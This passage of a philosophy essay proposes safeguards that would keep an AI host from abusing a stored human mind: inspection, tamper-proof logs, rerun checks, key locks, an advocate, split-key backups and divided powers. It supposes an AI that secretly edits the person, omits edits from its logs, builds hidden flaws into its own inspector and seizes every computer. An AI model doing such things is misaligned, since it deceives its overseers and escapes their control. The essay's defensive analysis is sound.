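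Inspection would reveal secret copies and prisoners, but the inspector would see Tomas's thoughts as well as what the AI had done to them. Persson and Savulescu, defending the God Machine's surveillance, observe that nobody accuses an all-knowing God of violating privacy. An inspection system, unlike God, could be hacked. If every host had to install the same entrance for inspectors, a single flaw in it could expose everyone, and Bostrom and Shulman warn that security breaches could lead to mass murder or alteration.

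Having the inspector forget what it saw protects privacy but destroys the evidence, so nobody could re-examine that evidence if the inspector wrongly cleared the AI. The inspector could leave a sealed copy that only a court could open, but thieves might target that copy. Inspection would also fail if the owner hid the computer or encrypted its contents.

A clever AI might build a hidden weakness into the inspector. To avoid this problem in AIs that enforce treaties, Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the less sophisticated party design the system and the more sophisticated party check it. Likewise, humans should design the inspector and let the AI look for faults, though this works only if humans can build a good enough inspector.

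### A record of every edit

A tamper-proof record would stop the AI from denying an edit later. The chained fingerprints that could reveal an erased refusal aren't enough if the AI holds the whole log, because it could rewrite every entry and recalculate the fingerprints. It should have to send the latest fingerprint to several outsiders every hour. They should not receive the full log, because a thief could learn a great deal about Tomas from it, while a fingerprint reveals nothing about him.

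The AI might leave an edit out of the record. To catch this, an inspector could take saved states from the beginning and end of a minute, rerun the minute from the first state with the same inputs, and check whether the result matched the second. It wouldn't match if the AI had edited Tomas during that minute. But Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same program twice produces twice as much experience. On that view, Tomas would live through the minute again, including any pain.

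Inspectors might therefore rerun only 1% of his time, chosen at random. They would have a 1% chance of catching a single secret edit and a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of catching at least one of a hundred edits. These checks could deter constant tinkering but would probably miss a single drastic change.

Tomas would be safer if the AI could not edit him by itself. Tamper-resistant hardware could block any edit unless an outsider also entered a key. This would slow down urgent repairs, so the AI should be able to pause Tomas by itself as long as it reports the pause immediately. The lock would fail if the AI copied him onto a computer without one, so inspection would still be necessary.

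### An advocate for people who cannot complain

Stored people can't complain, earn money or change hosts, so competition between hosts does little to protect them. Chomanski describes a similar problem for emulated animals, and suggests letting other people sue on the animals' behalf and keep part of any damages. He concedes that the people who sue would profit from abuse.

A levy on all hosts could instead pay for an independent advocate for Tomas. The AI would have to convince the advocate before changing Tomas's file, so it could no longer treat his silence as permission. The advocate would need access to private parts of his mind and might leak what they learned. They might also become friendly with the hosts, have too many clients, or decide that a calmer Tomas would be better off. Because of that last risk, an advocate should be able to block an edit but never to approve one that Tomas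 has refused while competent.

### Leaving and keeping a backup

A right to move to another host would let Tomas escape mistreatment without first having to prove it. It would also give the AI more reason to take his complaints seriously. Bostrom and Shulman think moving a mind between computers can preserve what matters in survival, and needn't be objectionable if the person agrees.

But moving a file means copying it and deleting the original, and the old host can't prove that it kept no copy. It might keep running a second Tomas who believed the move had failed. Thieves could also steal a copy during each transfer, and Bostrom and Shulman say that pirating a digital mind can amount to kidnapping. The right to move would be useless if nobody else would take him, if he couldn't pay, or if the AI had edited out his wish to leave. The advocate could check for such an edit by talking to him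 regularly on a neutral computer.

An unedited backup protects against losing the original Tomas forever and would let an earlier Tomas review later changes. It should include the raw scan, from before the AI filled any gaps, and the first state in which he could think clearly.

The backup is also another complete Tomas for someone to steal, or for the AI to question repeatedly until he agrees. Five custodians could encrypt it and split the key so that any three of them could open it. Stealing him would then require three custodians to conspire, and the backup could still be opened if two lost their shares of the key. The backup would be useless if the AI had altered the scan before handing it over.

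### Dividing the powers over Tomas

These safeguards would leave the AI able to run Tomas but take away much of its power to decide his fate.

| Action | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Pausing him in an emergency | The AI, which must tell the advocate at once and restart him by a fixed deadline unless the advocate agrees to wait |
| Filling gaps left by the scan | The AI, after an independent team checks its estimates and the outside keyholder unlocks the file |
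| Relieving terror when he can't decide | The AI, the advocate and the keyholder together, for a limited time |
| Weakening his temper | Tomas, after talking to the advocate on a neutral computer; the keyholder then unlocks the edit |
| Making another running copy | Tomas |
| Moving to another host | Tomas, or the advocate while he is stored |
| Deleting him | Tomas, after a long delay and several conversations |

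The delay before deletion protects a grieving man from a decision he can't reverse. The keyholder and the advocate should be different people, chosen by different bodies, so the AI can't gain control of both by corrupting one.

All of this has to be in place before the AI receives the file. If it has already taken control of every computer, no rival host can accept Tomas and no inspector can force it to open its machines. The most it could then do for him is set up truly independent parties and give them the keys.

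### A perfectly benevolent controller

Chomanski's just Balthasar needs no monitoring. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, thinks that even a benevolent superintelligent AI would enslave us, because we would live as we liked only for as long as it allowed. He thinks power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason", meaning that those who hold it must justify themselves and others can stop them if the justification fails. For us to be free, the AI would have to be unable to harm us, not just unwilling, and Sparrow doubts that we could build such limits into a superintelligence.

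Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that the same argument would imply we shouldn't want God to exist. He imagines a decadent future humanity that sets out to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten its comforts. An AI that could stop this would dominate humanity, but the future would be better with it. Luck concludes that we should want to be free, but not so free that nobody could overrule us for the right reasons. He compares this with the philosopher Anca Gheaus's view that parents should have some power over their children but should dominate them as little as possible.

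Luck is probably right that some domination is worth accepting to prevent an atrocity. But his ideal AI would also leave people as much freedom as possible. It can stop Tomas from hitting anyone without the power to rewrite him in secret, so even by Luck's standard it should give up that power.

A benevolent AI might also misunderstand what Tomas wants, and an attacker might take it over. Even if it never made a mistake, Tomas couldn't tell it apart from a patient deceiver, so he would have little reason to believe he could safely refuse its requests. Independent safeguards would give him that reason, which would make his consent worth more to an AI that cared about it.

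If the AI were perfectly good, never made mistakes, had no weakness an attacker could exploit, and could prove all this to Tomas, he wouldn't need inspectors to protect him from abuse, and their intrusion on his privacy would no longer be worthwhile. But he would still be living by the AI's permission. The AI could remedy that fairly easily by letting him leave and giving someone else the second key.
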